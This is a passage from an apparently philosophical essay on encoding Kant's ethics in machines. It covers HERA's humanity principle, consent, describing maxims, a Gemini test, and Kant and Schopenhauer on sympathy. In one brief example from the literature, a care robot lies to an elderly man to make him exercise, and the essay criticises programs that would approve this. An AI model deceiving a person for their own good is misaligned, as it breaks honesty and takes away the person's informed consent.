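Bob must rescue Alice, but only because the model gives him no goal when he refrains. Suppose he refrains in order to finish his lunch, which he enjoys. Each action now has one beneficiary, and Lindner and Bentzen let the agent choose freely, or at random, when the numbers are equal. If Bob is having lunch with a friend and wants the friend to enjoy it too, lunch has two beneficiaries and the principle requires him to carry on eating. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible second condition, to protect as many people as possible from being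 harmed by circumstances, which would favour Alice. But this condition still considers only the number of people, so it would have Bob hold an umbrella over two people in the rain instead of pulling one out of the lake.

HERA already contains a way to repair this. Lindner and colleagues' earlier models give each consequence a whole number for how good or bad it is, and the Kantian models replace these numbers with signs. A programmer could restore the numbers in the meritorious principle, though someone would still have to choose them. Alice's life would then count for more than two lunches. Because the principle applies only to actions that have passed the humanity test, good consequences still could not justify using people.

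Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that they couldn't handle another of Kant's examples. Bob has the talent to become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Laziness harms nobody, and both ways of life benefit Bob, so the meritorious principle doesn't favor either. Kant objects that laziness, though consistent with preserving humanity, does nothing to advance it. Lindner and Bentzen can't see what advancing humanity would mean beyond a feeling of happiness. They also refuse to solve the problem by adding admirers of Bob's paintings to the example, since Kant regards developing one's talents as a duty to oneself.

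The difficulty shows how far the program has moved from Kant. His formula protects people's capacity to set ends, but a plus in the table means only that something is good for somebody. The slides for the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* accurately describe HERA's Kantian principle as taking account of individual patients "and their benefits". So in one respect the program is more open to suffering than Kant's own principle, because its table can include a row for a person's pain.

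### Dignity and the size of the stakes

A surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. The program forbids this on both readings, because removing the organs affects the donor and helps to cause the surgeon's goals, none of which benefits the donor. It would forbid this even if the organs could save five million people, because the formula doesn't add up the benefits to everyone else. It checks each person separately and is false if the check fails for even one.

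This is how logic can express dignity, a worth that we can't trade against other goods. Kamm (2024) describes a side constraint as a factor that has priority over producing the greater good, instead of merely weighing against it. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) bases its approach to fairness in AI on the same idea, that nobody's rational nature should be subordinate to the ends of another individual or group. As Kleingeld notes, the idea also informs the ethical codes for medical research on human beings, which forbid researchers to experiment on someone in secret, however useful the results would be.

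A utilitarian will reply that each of the five patients has as much to lose as the donor, and that a rule that gives the same verdict for five lives as for five million gives those lives too little weight. HERA's utilitarian principle, by contrast, counts lives. For the trolley case, Lindner and colleagues assign −1 to the death of the one person and −5 to the deaths of the five, with +1 and +5 if they live. Pulling the lever scores 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4. With five hundred people on the main track, the gap between the scores would be much larger, but the humanity test would give the same answer.

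A Kantian can answer that the surgeon still has a duty to help the five and must look for other ways to do it. If there are none, the Kantian has to accept their deaths, as many people do in the surgeon's case.

The verdict is harder to accept when the harm is trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a concert usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a small child about to fall through a balcony railing. In the program's terms, the push affects the spectator and helps cause the rescue, which does nothing for him. Both readings therefore forbid the push, and the table gives it the same minus as a killing.

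One remedy is a better definition of using someone. On one view discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent uses someone only if she also intends that person's presence or participation to contribute to her goal. The usher would rather the spectator weren't there, so she isn't using him, but the surgeon needs the donor. This seems right, and a programmer could add it to the model. But it doesn't help if a doctor could save five lives with one drop of an unwilling bystander's blood, because the doctor does need the bystander.

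Samuel Kerstein goes further by letting other moral reasons outweigh the ban. Kleingeld calls this a significant departure from Kant, who wrote "never". But anyone who would take the drop of blood and spare the donor must at some point consider the size of the harm, which pluses and minuses can't express.

### The pear tree in the program's notation

The program can also evaluate the two versions of Ruth's case. In the model below, "fell" means the robot has the tree cut down, and the goal is to give Ruth's son what he wants. In version A, Ruth would stop the work if she knew, so the tree is cut down only if she remains unaware.

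| | Version A: Ruth doesn't know | Version B: Ruth reluctantly agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | unaware := fell; treeGone := fell ∧ unaware; grief := treeGone | treeGone := fell; grief := treeGone |
| Goal | treeGone | treeGone |
| Who is affected | (treeGone, son, +); (unaware, Ruth, −); (grief, Ruth, −) | (treeGone, son, +); (grief, Ruth, −) |
| Narrow reading | Forbids felling | Permits felling |
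| Broad reading | Forbids felling | Forbids felling |
| After deleting the row for grief | Both readings forbid | Both readings permit |

In version A, Ruth's ignorance affects her and helps to bring about the goal, which benefits only her son. The robot would be using her, so the program forbids the felling whichever reading the programmer has chosen, and her grief plays no part in that decision.

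In version B, the felling affects Ruth only by causing her grief, which is a side effect because the tree would be gone even if she didn't mind. Under the narrow reading, the robot therefore isn't using her and may fell the tree. The broad reading covers everyone the action affects, so it forbids the felling. If the programmer deletes the row (grief, Ruth, −), the calculation no longer includes Ruth and both readings permit the felling.

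On the narrow reading, then, the robot records her grief but gives it no weight in the verdict. On the broad reading, her grief can change the verdict, but mild regret would have the same effect. A programmer could add the birds to the list of moral patients, but the husband's memory and the blossom can enter the table only if they are good or bad for somebody on that list.

Even the prohibition in version A is easy to overturn. Ruth's son may also sincerely want her to have a brighter kitchen. If the programmer keeps the original goal, adds "more light" as a second one and records it in the table as good for Ruth, then the robot treats both her and her son as ends. The program then permits the felling in both versions and on both readings, even without her knowledge.

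Lindner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a care robot lies to the elderly Mr. Smith, telling him that it will be sent to the junkyard unless he does his exercises. He starts exercising and his health improves. They found that utilitarianism permits the lie and double effect forbids it. The later Kantian definitions would also permit it, because the false belief is a means to a goal that benefits Mr. Smith. Kant famously condemned lying, so a program that follows his formula should not approve of this lie so easily.

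### The missing term for consent

Both cases go wrong because the model has no term for consent. A programmer would not fix this by recording Ruth's agreement as a background condition and writing treeGone := fell ∧ agrees. Her agreement would then work like the unbroken bulb in the light switch example, helping to determine whether the tree comes down but not whether the robot may cut it down. The broad reading would still forbid the felling after she had said yes.

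Consent is central to Kant's explanation of why the false promise is wrong. He says that the lender "cannot possibly consent to my way of behaving toward him". The program's version of the case includes only Alice's loss of 100 dollars, without the promise or the deception. If Alice knowingly gave Bob the money, and the table still recorded the loss as bad for her, the program would classify his accepting the gift as wrong.

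Kleingeld builds her definition around this passage. In her view, you use someone merely as a means if you use them for your ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine consent to being used in that way. Consent that results from deception doesn't count. Even genuine consent isn't enough if you would have used the person without it. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who selects victims for medical experiments, one of whom sincerely wants to take part for the good of humanity. The dictator still uses him merely as a means, because she would have experimented on him whatever he wanted.

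Applying this to Ruth takes more than adding her "yes" to the model. The robot would also need a rule to stop if she says no, and it would need to follow that rule because she is a person, not because refusals are inconvenient. HERA can represent an action's consequences, but the programmer sets the action from outside, so the model doesn't contain the robot's reasons for choosing it.

Other Kantians doubt that consent is enough on its own. *Never Merely as a Means* argues that it matters for some of the duties behind the ban on using people merely as means, but not for others, and Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, defends her account against critics. Requiring some form of consent would still greatly improve a care robot. The requirement would rule out the lie to Mr. Smith, and the secret felling even if the son meant well.

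It wouldn't help with Ruth's grief. In version B she knows the facts and has agreed, so a robot that would have respected her refusal could go ahead. Any remaining reason to hesitate would have to come from the other half of Kant's formula, that the robot must treat her as an end.

### Who fills in the table

Olson, who formalized the universal law test, objects in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that the humanity program rests on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". The complaint is justified in that Lindner and Bentzen give no rule for deciding when something affects a person, or whether the effect is good or bad. The causal reasoning is exact, but someone has to use their own judgement to enter the effects it starts from.

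In a sense, the notion *should* also be subjective. Whether losing the tree hurts Ruth depends on Ruth, and no definition could settle it without asking or observing her. The weakness is that the table contains the programmer's or the robot's opinion of how she feels, and the program cannot check that opinion against hers.

Deleting a minus from the table can never make the humanity test stricter. It can only free the agent from having to treat someone as an end or remove an obstacle to doing so. A robot that overlooks somebody's pain is therefore always at least as free to act as one that notices it. Lindner and Bentzen accept part of this deliberately. Their models represent what the agent believes, so an agent doesn't count as using people it unknowingly affects. That is a reasonable excuse for a person who couldn't have known, but it gives the designer of a care robot no reason to make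 it more observant.

HERA can at least explain its verdicts. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney extended it to identify which facts were necessary or sufficient for a judgement. Ruth's son could learn from this that the robot refused to cut down the tree because of his mother's grief. If nobody had entered her grief into the system, the explanation for cutting down the tree wouldn't mention it.

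## How a situation is described before it is tested

Someone has to fill in the table of who is affected before the humanity program can work anything out. Similarly, the universal law test can only be applied to a maxim that someone has already put into words. Olson accepts this limitation in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* and illustrates it with Karli's plan to murder Jan, her rival for a job. If a programmer enters the plan as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which is true, the logic may permit it.

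Under the universal law, everyone who wants a job destroys some collection of cells, as we all do whenever we scratch an itch or chop a carrot. This makes nobody's job less secure, so Karli can will the law and her plan together. The reasoning is valid, but the description it starts from leaves out the fact that Jan dies.

*Mistakes We Make* (2002) divides moral judgment into recognition, deliberation and decision. Singh's and Olson's programs automate deliberation but leave recognition to the person who enters the maxim. The care robot has the same gap. It refused to have Ruth's pear tree cut down in secret because its maxim included not telling her. But it could have recorded the son's request as "When a family member asks for garden work, I will book a contractor, so that the work gets done." If everyone did this, garden work would still get done, so the maxim passes and the robot never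 tests the secrecy. The robot might also class the request as routine and not test it at all.

### Trimming a maxim until it passes

Someone who wants a particular verdict can exploit this by tailoring the maxim. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everyone adopted this maxim, only the few people called John Doe would lie. Others would still trust what they hear, so John Doe would get his money. The maxim therefore passes, although Singh thinks it should be prohibited.

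Singh considers the obvious answer, that a person's name is morally irrelevant, but points out that it requires a definition of morally relevant circumstances, which the program doesn't have. Olson avoids the problem by leaving circumstances out of maxims, but circumstances often matter. Sanwoolu imagines someone who has promised Toby $5,000 under duress. Most people would say this promise isn't binding. In Olson's logic, a programmer could mention the duress only by building it into the description of the act, but then that description could be tailored. Olson agrees that context matters in moral reasoning and hopes to find a safe way to include it.

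A better Kantian answer to John Doe is that he is lying about his maxim. A maxim is the principle a person really acts on, and Doe would tell the same lie if his name were Richard Roe. A programmer could check a machine similarly by changing the name in its input and seeing whether it still plans to lie. If it does, the name is not part of its maxim.

This check exposes dishonest descriptions, but an honest description can also leave something out. Singh imagines a military drone whose maxim is to bomb a factory beside a hospital so that the war ends sooner. The hospital appears in the maxim because Singh knows that hospitals matter. A drone that had never learned this could sincerely adopt a maxim that doesn't mention the hospital, and no test of sincerity would reveal the omission.

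A bad description can also make a harmless act look wrong. Singh mentions critics who argue that Kant must forbid a man to marry a man, because if all men did so, sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians often reply that the critics have misdescribed the man's maxim, which is to marry someone he loves, and that everyone can act on that maxim. To describe the maxim correctly, a machine would need to know that people generally marry for love, a fact about society that it can't get from the categorical imperative.

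### Which facts belong in the maxim?

Anscombe thought Kant's procedure for testing maxims was "useless" because the result depends on how the action is described. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, explains the objection with Anscombe's example of a man who pumps poisoned water into a house full of Nazis. We can truthfully say that he is moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the inhabitants. Everyone could act on a maxim of moving their arm, but according to Vaccarino Bremner, a maxim of fatally poisoning the inhabitants leads to a contradiction. None of the four descriptions mentions that the inhabitants are Nazis, which many people would want to know before judging him.

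A Kantian can rule out some of these descriptions. A maxim includes the agent's purpose, and this man moves his arm to kill the people in the house, so a maxim that mentions only his arm is incomplete. But many important facts have nothing to do with anyone's purpose. Dancy gives a chain of such facts. Causing someone pain is wrong. It is not wrong if the pain is a lawful punishment for a recognised offence, but it is wrong after all if the court convicted the person unjustly.

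A prison officer might act on the maxim of carrying out the court's sentences in order to uphold the law. The officer may be sincere, and the maxim passes the universal law test. If a prisoner was unjustly convicted, that would change our view of the case, but the test doesn't require the officer to ask about the trial. As Dancy says, the categorical imperative doesn't act "as a test of whether a consideration is morally relevant".

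Dancy is a particularist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists regard moral principles as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need. Their opponents, the generalists, hold that moral thought depends on a suitable supply of principles. A generalist could reply to Dancy with a longer principle that permits the lawful punishment of guilty people. But the law itself may be unjust, and it isn't clear that the exceptions ever end. The charge of blindness doesn't depend on who is right, because even if morality consists entirely of principles, an agent must still notice the facts that make them apply.

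### Herman's rules of moral salience

Herman agrees that the categorical imperative can't select the facts it judges. In her view, people select these facts using rules of moral salience they learn growing up. For example, a child might learn that frightening people is a serious matter. The rule helps the child notice someone's fear, which can then go into a maxim, but it doesn't settle how much the fear should count or what to do about it.

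In *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) compares this ability to literacy. Someone who can name and date the great nineteenth-century operas but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi isn't musically literate. Moral literacy is a learned capacity to acquire moral knowledge and use it in judgment and action. The comparison suggests that the care robot needs more than a database, because the robot could store the date of the husband's death and the name of whoever planted the tree without connecting either fact to the son's request.

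An upbringing can also teach people to overlook things. Herman acknowledges that some of the values we grow up with come from unjust or morally limited institutions. A child raised in a house with servants might learn to notice a guest's tiredness but not a maid's. The universal law test won't correct this unless the child's maxim mentions the maid's tiredness, and a child who has learned not to notice it won't include it.

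Vaccarino Bremner doubts that Kant's theory contains these rules. Herman bases them on what Kant calls the fact of reason, our consciousness of being bound by the moral law. She thinks this consciousness directs our attention to the conditions of human agency, and so to what matters in a situation. But Kant's passage introducing the fact of reason goes straight on to the formula of universal law. If that formula is what he means by "the moral law", the passage gives Herman no separate source for her rules.

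Even if Herman's interpretation is right, it covers only the most general guidance. An idea of human agency might lead us to look for deception and coercion, which interfere with people's choices. It is less obvious how that idea would lead us to notice that a pear tree means something to a widow, which we learn by living with people who have lost someone.

### O'Neill on deciding and observing

Onora O'Neill thinks the particularists are asking the wrong question, because they judge situations as spectators do. Practical judgment is about what to do, so it concerns an act that doesn't exist yet. Noticing what is going on is important, she says, but it is an "early warning system" that comes before practical judgment. We can't consider whether to stop bullying until we notice it, and then we still have to decide. Di Maria's *Kant on Practical Judgment* (2019) treats an interpretation developed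 by O'Neill and others as one way Kant leaves agents room for judgment, against the usual view that he leaves them hardly any.

Vaccarino Bremner replies that describing a situation and testing it are not so separate. When we see something as bullying and not as teasing, we already have a reason to intervene. This seems right, since we make much of the moral judgment when we choose the word. O'Neill's position may still be a good defence of Kant, because a theory of how to decide needn't also be a theory of how to observe. But it doesn't help someone building a robot, because the robot must also notice when something morally important is happening.

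### Moving between the rule and the case

Vaccarino Bremner looks for the missing ability in Kant's *Critique of Judgment*, which distinguishes two uses of judgment. We use determining judgment to apply a rule we already have to a particular case, and reflective judgment to find a rule when we have only the case. In Kant's example from biology, we start from the principle that nature does nothing in vain. Studying living things with this principle in mind, we arrive at a more specific one, that every part of an organism is both an end and a means. Vaccarino Bremner thinks moral maxims develop in a similar way.

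Her example is a dinner between two friends, Marisol and Lamar. Lamar has just lost his job, and Marisol spends the evening talking excitedly about new career opportunities without noticing his discomfort. Marisol's maxim of sharing good news with a friend passes the test. If she paid attention to Lamar, she might see that "bragging" better describes what she is doing. She would then revise her maxim and better understand what it takes to be a good friend.

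Moral ideas can, in turn, guide what we look for. The idea of humanity, for instance, might lead Marisol to consider Lamar's feelings. New concepts can have this effect on a whole society. Members of a women's collective at Cornell University coined "sexual harassment" while discussing experiences they had in common. A woman who had thought of her own behaviour as poorly contained rage could now see it as fighting back against a harasser.

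This explains how a maxim can improve after someone notices that it doesn't fit, but it explains less well why they notice. Marisol has always known her duties to her friends, yet she misses Lamar's discomfort for a whole evening. A principle can usefully prompt her to ask how he is, but she also has to be able to read the answer in his face.

Dunn's account is close to Vaccarino Bremner's but gives feeling a larger part. *Kant on Moral Feeling and Practical Judgment* begins with Kant's point that rules can't fully determine their own application. If we needed a second rule to tell us when to apply the first, we would need a third for the second, and so on. Kant mentions doctors and lawyers who know many rules but can't apply them to an actual case. In Dunn's view, we stop the regress by comparing the rule with a possible action and feeling whether they belong together. Dunn admits that this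 is a reconstruction and that Kant never explicitly describes practical judgment as involving feeling.

Dunn also separates practical judgment from the perception of circumstances. The particular we judge is a possible action, "not the background conditions for such an action". *Reflections of Reason* (2023) similarly observes that practical judgment starts from a principle and aims to bring about something that doesn't yet exist. So Dunn's theory may explain how we recognise that a remark would be a lie, but it doesn't explain how a robot would notice Ruth's grief.

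Kant thought that ethics requires judgment. In a passage from the *Metaphysics of Morals* that Vaccarino Bremner quotes, he says that wide duties raise questions about how to apply a maxim, and that we must use judgment to answer them by providing further maxims. But he also says that judgment is a talent that "cannot be taught but only practiced", and *Kant and the Problem of Practical Judgment* finds his explanations of how to apply the moral law fragmentary and incomplete. Judgment is therefore part of Kant's theory, but most of the knowledge it requires comes from experience. A human Kantian gains this experience by growing up, while a machine has to get it from its builders or its training.

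### Gemini and the inefficient oven

Sanwoolu thinks language models already have a substitute for judgment. Gemini and similar models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called self-attention to calculate how much each word in a passage should affect the interpretation of the others. This helps them interpret "lies" differently in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". Sanwoolu compares this with Kantian judgment because both require putting a particular item under the right general heading. A model with this ability might therefore form maxims that take account of the morally important facts.

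To test this, Sanwoolu told Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven and asked what Harry's maxim was and whether it could be universalized. After Gemini answered, Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims. Gemini produced four in all.

| Harry's possible maxim | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Bake bread in an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy and resources | Fails |
| Use whatever appliances are available, regardless of their efficiency | Probably fails |
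| Use the inefficient oven because he can't afford a better one | May pass or fail, depending on the wording and context |
| Use it this once, but work towards a more sustainable solution | More likely to pass |

Sanwoolu sees the third maxim as a sign of sensitivity to economic disparity and the fourth as resembling an understanding of moral progress. The answers are relevant, and Gemini raised the possibility that Harry was poor even though nothing in the question hinted at it. But Sanwoolu had already pointed out that the oven was inefficient, which a less observant agent might have missed. A harder test would describe Harry's whole afternoon, mention the oven's electricity consumption among the other details, and ask whether he had done anything questionable.

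The list also reproduces the tailoring problem. Harry bakes the same bread in the same oven under every maxim, yet the verdict ranges from failure to a likely pass. Nothing in the story suggests that he is short of money or plans to do better. Gemini can propose maxims he might have had but has no basis for saying which one he acted on.

Gemini objects to wasteful baking because of its results, such as depleted resources, whereas a Kantian should object that Harry can't will a world in which the resources he needs have run out. Sanwoolu calls Gemini's performance a simulation of sensitivity and says it isn't evidence of moral deliberation. One conversation with one model in 2024 isn't enough to support even the more modest claim that transformers have a functional equivalent of practical judgment.

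The argument from self-attention is weaker still. Every transformer has this mechanism, including one trained only on weather records. If a language model is sensitive to moral considerations, that must have a lot to do with its training. Models like Gemini first learn to predict the next word, and a word can be important for prediction without being morally important. For example, a model that reads "Dad's old pear tree is blocking Mum's kitchen window" may use "Dad's" only to work out which tree the writer means, and then draft a message to a tree surgeon.

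Sanwoolu also borrows from Dunn's theory but sets aside the role of feeling. If Dunn is right that only feeling can stop the regress of rules, a machine without feelings can't judge as we do. But something other than feeling may also be able to stop it. A neural network doesn't use explicit rules to classify a sentence as describing a lie, so it doesn't need further rules for applying them. Tsu defends the particularist view that rules play no essential role when people perceive moral properties. If this is true of people, a network's lack of explicit rules is no reason to think it can't be sensitive to moral features.

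### Noticing without judgment

A machine that lacks judgment in Kant's sense may still be able to notice what matters. Sanwoolu notes that nobody would blame a sniffer dog for missing illegal drugs. The dog knows nothing about the law, but it detects drugs that the officer holding its lead would miss. A robot might likewise reliably pick up signs of grief without understanding grief or caring about it. That would be enough to supply a missing input, because the test requires only a good description from this stage.

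A machine may sometimes describe a situation better than a person would. Sanwoolu gives the example of prescribing a diabetes drug without harming the patient. A drug that works well for diabetes may be dangerous because of another condition the patient has. The morally relevant fact is in the patient's medical history, and a machine that checks the whole history every time could be safer than a tired doctor.

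Researchers can test whether a model is sensitive in this way by changing one fact at a time. They could tell it in one version that Ruth's late husband planted the tree and in another that a previous owner did, and see whether it proposes to talk to her first. They should also change a detail that ought to make no difference, such as the colour of the fence. Such experiments would be much better evidence than the conversation about Harry.

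A language model's training resembles the upbringing that Herman describes, including its faults. People have written a great deal about grief, so a model has had many chances to learn what a tree might mean to a widow. But it can also learn to overlook what most writers overlook. A model trained only on texts from before the Cornell group's discussions would have no term for sexual harassment and might describe it as flirting.

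Sanwoolu proposes training models to infer Kantian agents' values by observing how they behave. This could teach a model which situations those agents take seriously. It is less suited to teaching maxims, because the same behaviour can come from different maxims, as with the two people who each gave a beggar a coin. The model would also need to be given the agents' reasons.

A language model could also write the maxims for a theorem prover to test. Singh suggests a similar system that would translate real situations into logic, possibly using machine learning. Anyone could then inspect the maxim and the proof, but would have to look at the original situation to find out what the language model had left out.

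Suppose the robot has such a system and leaves nothing out. In version B of the pear tree case, where Ruth knows the truth and reluctantly agrees, the robot's maxim might be "When a grieving widow has reluctantly agreed, I will have the tree her late husband planted cut down, to please her son." If everyone did this, the trees would still come down and the sons would still be pleased, so the maxim passes the universal law test. The robot has included Ruth's grief in the maxim, but the test gives it no reason to hesitate.

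## Suffering, the duty to help and the place of sympathy

The universal law test gave the robot no reason to hesitate over Ruth's pear tree, even when the maxim included her grief. A full Kantian agent has more than this test to guide it, because Kant also requires us to make other people's happiness one of our ends. Critics doubt that this duty makes an agent responsive to suffering, and they usually start from Kant's portrait of a man who is cold towards the sufferings of others but helps them anyway.

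### The man who helps without sympathy

Kant discusses three helpers. The first has a sympathetic nature and enjoys making people happy. Kant finds his conduct amiable and thinks it deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". The second is the same man after his own grief has extinguished his sympathy. He still makes himself help because it is his duty, and Kant says his helping has moral worth only then. The third man has always been cold.

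Kant objects that the first helper does the right thing by luck. Kant compares sympathy with the desire for honour, which leads to good actions when it happens to coincide with the common good. In Herman's well-known example of how sympathy can go wrong, you see someone late at night struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum, and you kindly help them, though they may be stealing art.

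Kant is trying to find out what makes a will good, and he points out that we can hardly tell whether someone acts from duty if he would have enjoyed the act anyway. He therefore removes the enjoyment from his example, much as an experimenter removes one possible cause to see whether another is enough. It doesn't follow that help is better when the helper feels nothing, and Kant calls the grieving man's condition a "deadly insensibility". But he also ranks the cold man's character far above a good-natured temperament, and a defender of Kant can't explain that ranking as a matter of method.

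Kant also argues that nobody can feel love on command, so the scriptural command to love our neighbours must mean "practical" love, which consists in helping them. A machine could obey that command whether or not it had any feelings.

Kant assumes that the cold man in his example already knows other people are suffering, and asks what moves him to act on that knowledge. The example therefore doesn't explain how someone without sympathy would find out who needs help, which is the first thing a care robot has to do.

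### Making other people's happiness an end

Kant gave a fuller account of helping in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, which he published twelve years after the *Groundwork*. Many readers never read the later book. In *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, Baron and Fahmy attribute several myths about Kant to this neglect, including the myth that the only feature of persons he cares about is their rationality.

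In this later book, Kant names two ends that everyone must adopt: one's own perfection and the happiness of others. I have no duty to seek my own happiness, because I unavoidably want it already. I also have no duty to make other people perfect, because a person's perfection consists in setting their own ends according to their own idea of duty, and I can't do that for them.

Kant also says that I can benefit another adult "only in accordance with his concepts of happiness", unless the person is severely mentally ill. I may refuse to give him something I doubt will make him happy, unless he has a right to it, and I must not help him with anything immoral. Otherwise, as Baron and Fahmy explain, I have to start from the ends he regards as making up his happiness.

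This answers part of the charge of blindness. The humanity program relied on a table in which a programmer recorded what was good or bad for Ruth. A robot with Kant's duty of beneficence, the duty to promote others' happiness, must defer to Ruth on most of those entries, which requires learning a good deal about her.

Kant also warns that a gift humiliates the recipient if the giver seems to want gratitude, so a rich helper should act as though the recipient honours him by accepting or, better still, help in secret. He even asks whether a rich man's help counts as charity when an unjust government made him rich and others poor.

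The duty of self-perfection also rules out some excuses. Baron and Fahmy give the example of someone who says "I'm no good at comforting the bereaved." Kant would expect this person to get better at it. If a care robot has the same defect, its builders can hardly excuse it by saying that the robot is just like that.

### Sickrooms and debtors' prisons

In the section on sympathy in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says we have a duty to take an active part in the fate of others, but no duty to feel sad when they are sad, since we can't produce feelings at will. We also have an indirect duty to cultivate our natural compassion and use it to help us fulfill the first duty. Kant therefore tells us to seek out the places where poor people lack basic necessities, and not to avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare ourselves pain.

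Fahmy (2009) argues in *Active Sympathetic Participation* that English readers have underestimated this duty because Kant's word *Teilnehmung* is usually translated as "sympathy", although "participation" is closer to what he means here. Kant contrasts two ways of sharing feelings. In one, feelings spread involuntarily between people who live near each other, like warmth or a contagious disease. The other is free and comes from practical reason, and only this one is a duty. In Fahmy's translation, it is the capacity and will "to communicate with each other in view of" one's feelings.

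That phrase could mean telling a friend that I share his sadness, or speaking to him in a way that my sadness has made more sensitive. On either reading, we owe other people something besides practical help. Most commentators have treated sympathy as merely a tool for beneficence. Schoenecker, in *Sympathie als praktische Teilnehmung*, criticises a 2021 commentary by Mark Timmons for reducing the duty to an indirect one, when Kant says outright that we have an obligation to free participation.

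Kant says little about how to cultivate a feeling, so Fahmy fills in the steps. We first have to notice how we react to other people's joy and pain. If we feel nothing, we should ask whether envy or resentment is the reason. Then we should decide which of our reactions we can endorse, because a clever lawyer can make us feel sorry for a drunk driver. Kant calls people who keep this kind of control over their feelings "sensitive" and those who lose it, so that others can manipulate them, "sentimental".

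A robot may have no natural compassion to cultivate, but it could still follow the advice about sickrooms by going where it is likely to find evidence of need. This would correct a fault in the humanity program, which left a robot freer to act the less pain it noticed. People can evade their obligations in the same way by avoiding sickrooms to keep their conscience clear, and Kant rules this out by making it a duty to look for need.

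### The friend who cannot be saved

In the same discussion, Kant admires a Stoic sage who wants a friend he can stand by in poverty, sickness or prison. But when the sage can't save his friend, he says to himself, "What is it to me?" Kant defends this response by arguing that if I can't help you and I let your pain infect me through my imagination, two people suffer although the misfortune has struck only one. There can't, he says, be a duty to increase the amount of ill in the world.

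This is a strange argument for Kant, since he elsewhere refuses to decide what is right by adding up goods and ills. It also leaves out the possibility that your pain may become easier to bear when someone shares it. And even if the argument works, it proves only that I have no duty to feel your pain myself, and I could still sit with you.

Vilhauer, in *Sages, Sympathy, and Suffering in Kant's Theory of Friendship*, thinks Kant's own principles commit him to the view that even a sage must suffer with a friend he can't help. We have a wide duty to adopt other people's permissible ends, and Vilhauer argues that we can't fulfil it without sympathy. This is plausible at least for ends that matter a lot to someone. If I have made your hope of walking again my own, I will surely feel something when the doctors say you won't.

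Kant's sage refuses to share the pain of a friend he can't help, because then two people would suffer instead of one. That argument gives a robot that feels nothing no reason to leave Ruth while she cries, since it wouldn't suffer by staying.

### Schopenhauer's case for compassion

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) admired Kant's theory of knowledge but thought he had given ethics a false foundation. He called the passage about the cold helper an "apotheosis of lovelessness" and was glad that the poet Friedrich Schiller had already mocked the idea. Schopenhauer thought that moral philosophers all agree that morality requires us to harm no one and to help everyone as far as we can, but disagree about why anybody would do it. His own answer is compassion, and he gives two main arguments against Kant's.

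Schopenhauer argues that nobody would look for a law to restrain his own will unless something had already moved him to care about other people. He thinks an abstract formula can't do this, and that it is about as useful against strong passions as a syringe against a great fire. So he suspects that a man who helps others without feeling for them acts out of fear and a superstitious obedience to duty.

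Under the universal law test, I must ask what I can will as a law for everyone. Schopenhauer's other argument is that I can answer only by consulting my own interests. Kant himself rejects hard-heartedness because the hard-hearted man may one day need help. Schopenhauer compares this reasoning to that of a miser who hears a fine sermon on charity and feels tempted to go begging.

Schopenhauer tells a story about two young men, Caius and Titus, to show that compassion is the real source of moral action. Each plans to murder a rival in love, certain that nobody will find out, but then gives up the plan. Caius may give any of several philosophers' reasons for stopping. If he gives Kant's, he says that his maxim was unfit to be a universal law and that he would have treated his rival merely as a means. Titus says that when he began the preparations, he saw for the first time what was going to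 happen to the other man, and felt sorry for him. Schopenhauer asks which of the two is the better man and which we would rather trust with our lives.

Most readers choose Titus, but the story has Caius explain himself in very stiff language. He could have said that his rival's life belonged to his rival, which is close to what the humanity test requires and sounds much less odd. Titus's explanation also has a weakness. He held back because he happened to picture the murder vividly, and he might not have held back if he had found his rival repulsive.

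The argument about the universal law test is the stronger of the two, at least against the formal programs. In Olson's logic, Karli's duty to help others rests entirely on her own need for help. The argument has less force against the humanity formula, under which Karli has reason to further Jan's ends because Jan is an end in herself. That reason would hold even if Karli never needed anything.

The argument about motives matters less for machines, because builders can design a program to act on its verdicts without compassion. Whether such a machine is really acting morally is a separate question. The practical worry for Ruth is that it may comply perfectly with a principle that takes no account of her.

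### Sympathy as a way of noticing

Baron and Fahmy defend Kant against the complaint that his ethics has no real use for sympathy. They argue that when we share other people's joy and sadness, we become attuned to what is going on in their lives and notice ways we could help. Nancy Sherman, another sympathetic reader of Kant, likewise treats emotions as ways of paying attention, through which we pick out what is morally important in a situation.

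It is a good answer, although Baron and Fahmy admit that Kant doesn't give it himself. His stated reason for cultivating sympathy is that nature gave us this impulse to do what the thought of duty "alone might not accomplish". They find the remark surprising, because Kant insists elsewhere that duty is a sufficient motive and that we shouldn't mix others with it. Perhaps he means that many people will give in to temptation unless sympathy counteracts it. That would make sympathy a reserve motive, which is quite different from a way of finding out who is in trouble.

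*Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse* defines Kantian compassion as the capacity to understand what contributes to other people's suffering or well-being, together with a commitment to act for their good. Feelings can help with this understanding, but they can also distort it. In Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the jurors feel for a white woman who says that a black man, Tom Robinson, assaulted her, and they convict him against the evidence. We may also feel very little for the people whom our actions will harm most through climate change, since some of them aren't born yet. The psychologist Paul Bloom and others therefore distinguish affective empathy, or feeling what another person feels, from cognitive empathy, or working out what they are going through, and Kantian compassion is much closer to the second.

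The courtroom example is less one-sided than it looks, because the jurors also felt far too little for Tom, and more sympathy for him might have saved him. But the general point seems right. A person can understand suffering without sharing it, and under the definition, people who don't easily share others' emotions can count as fully virtuous.

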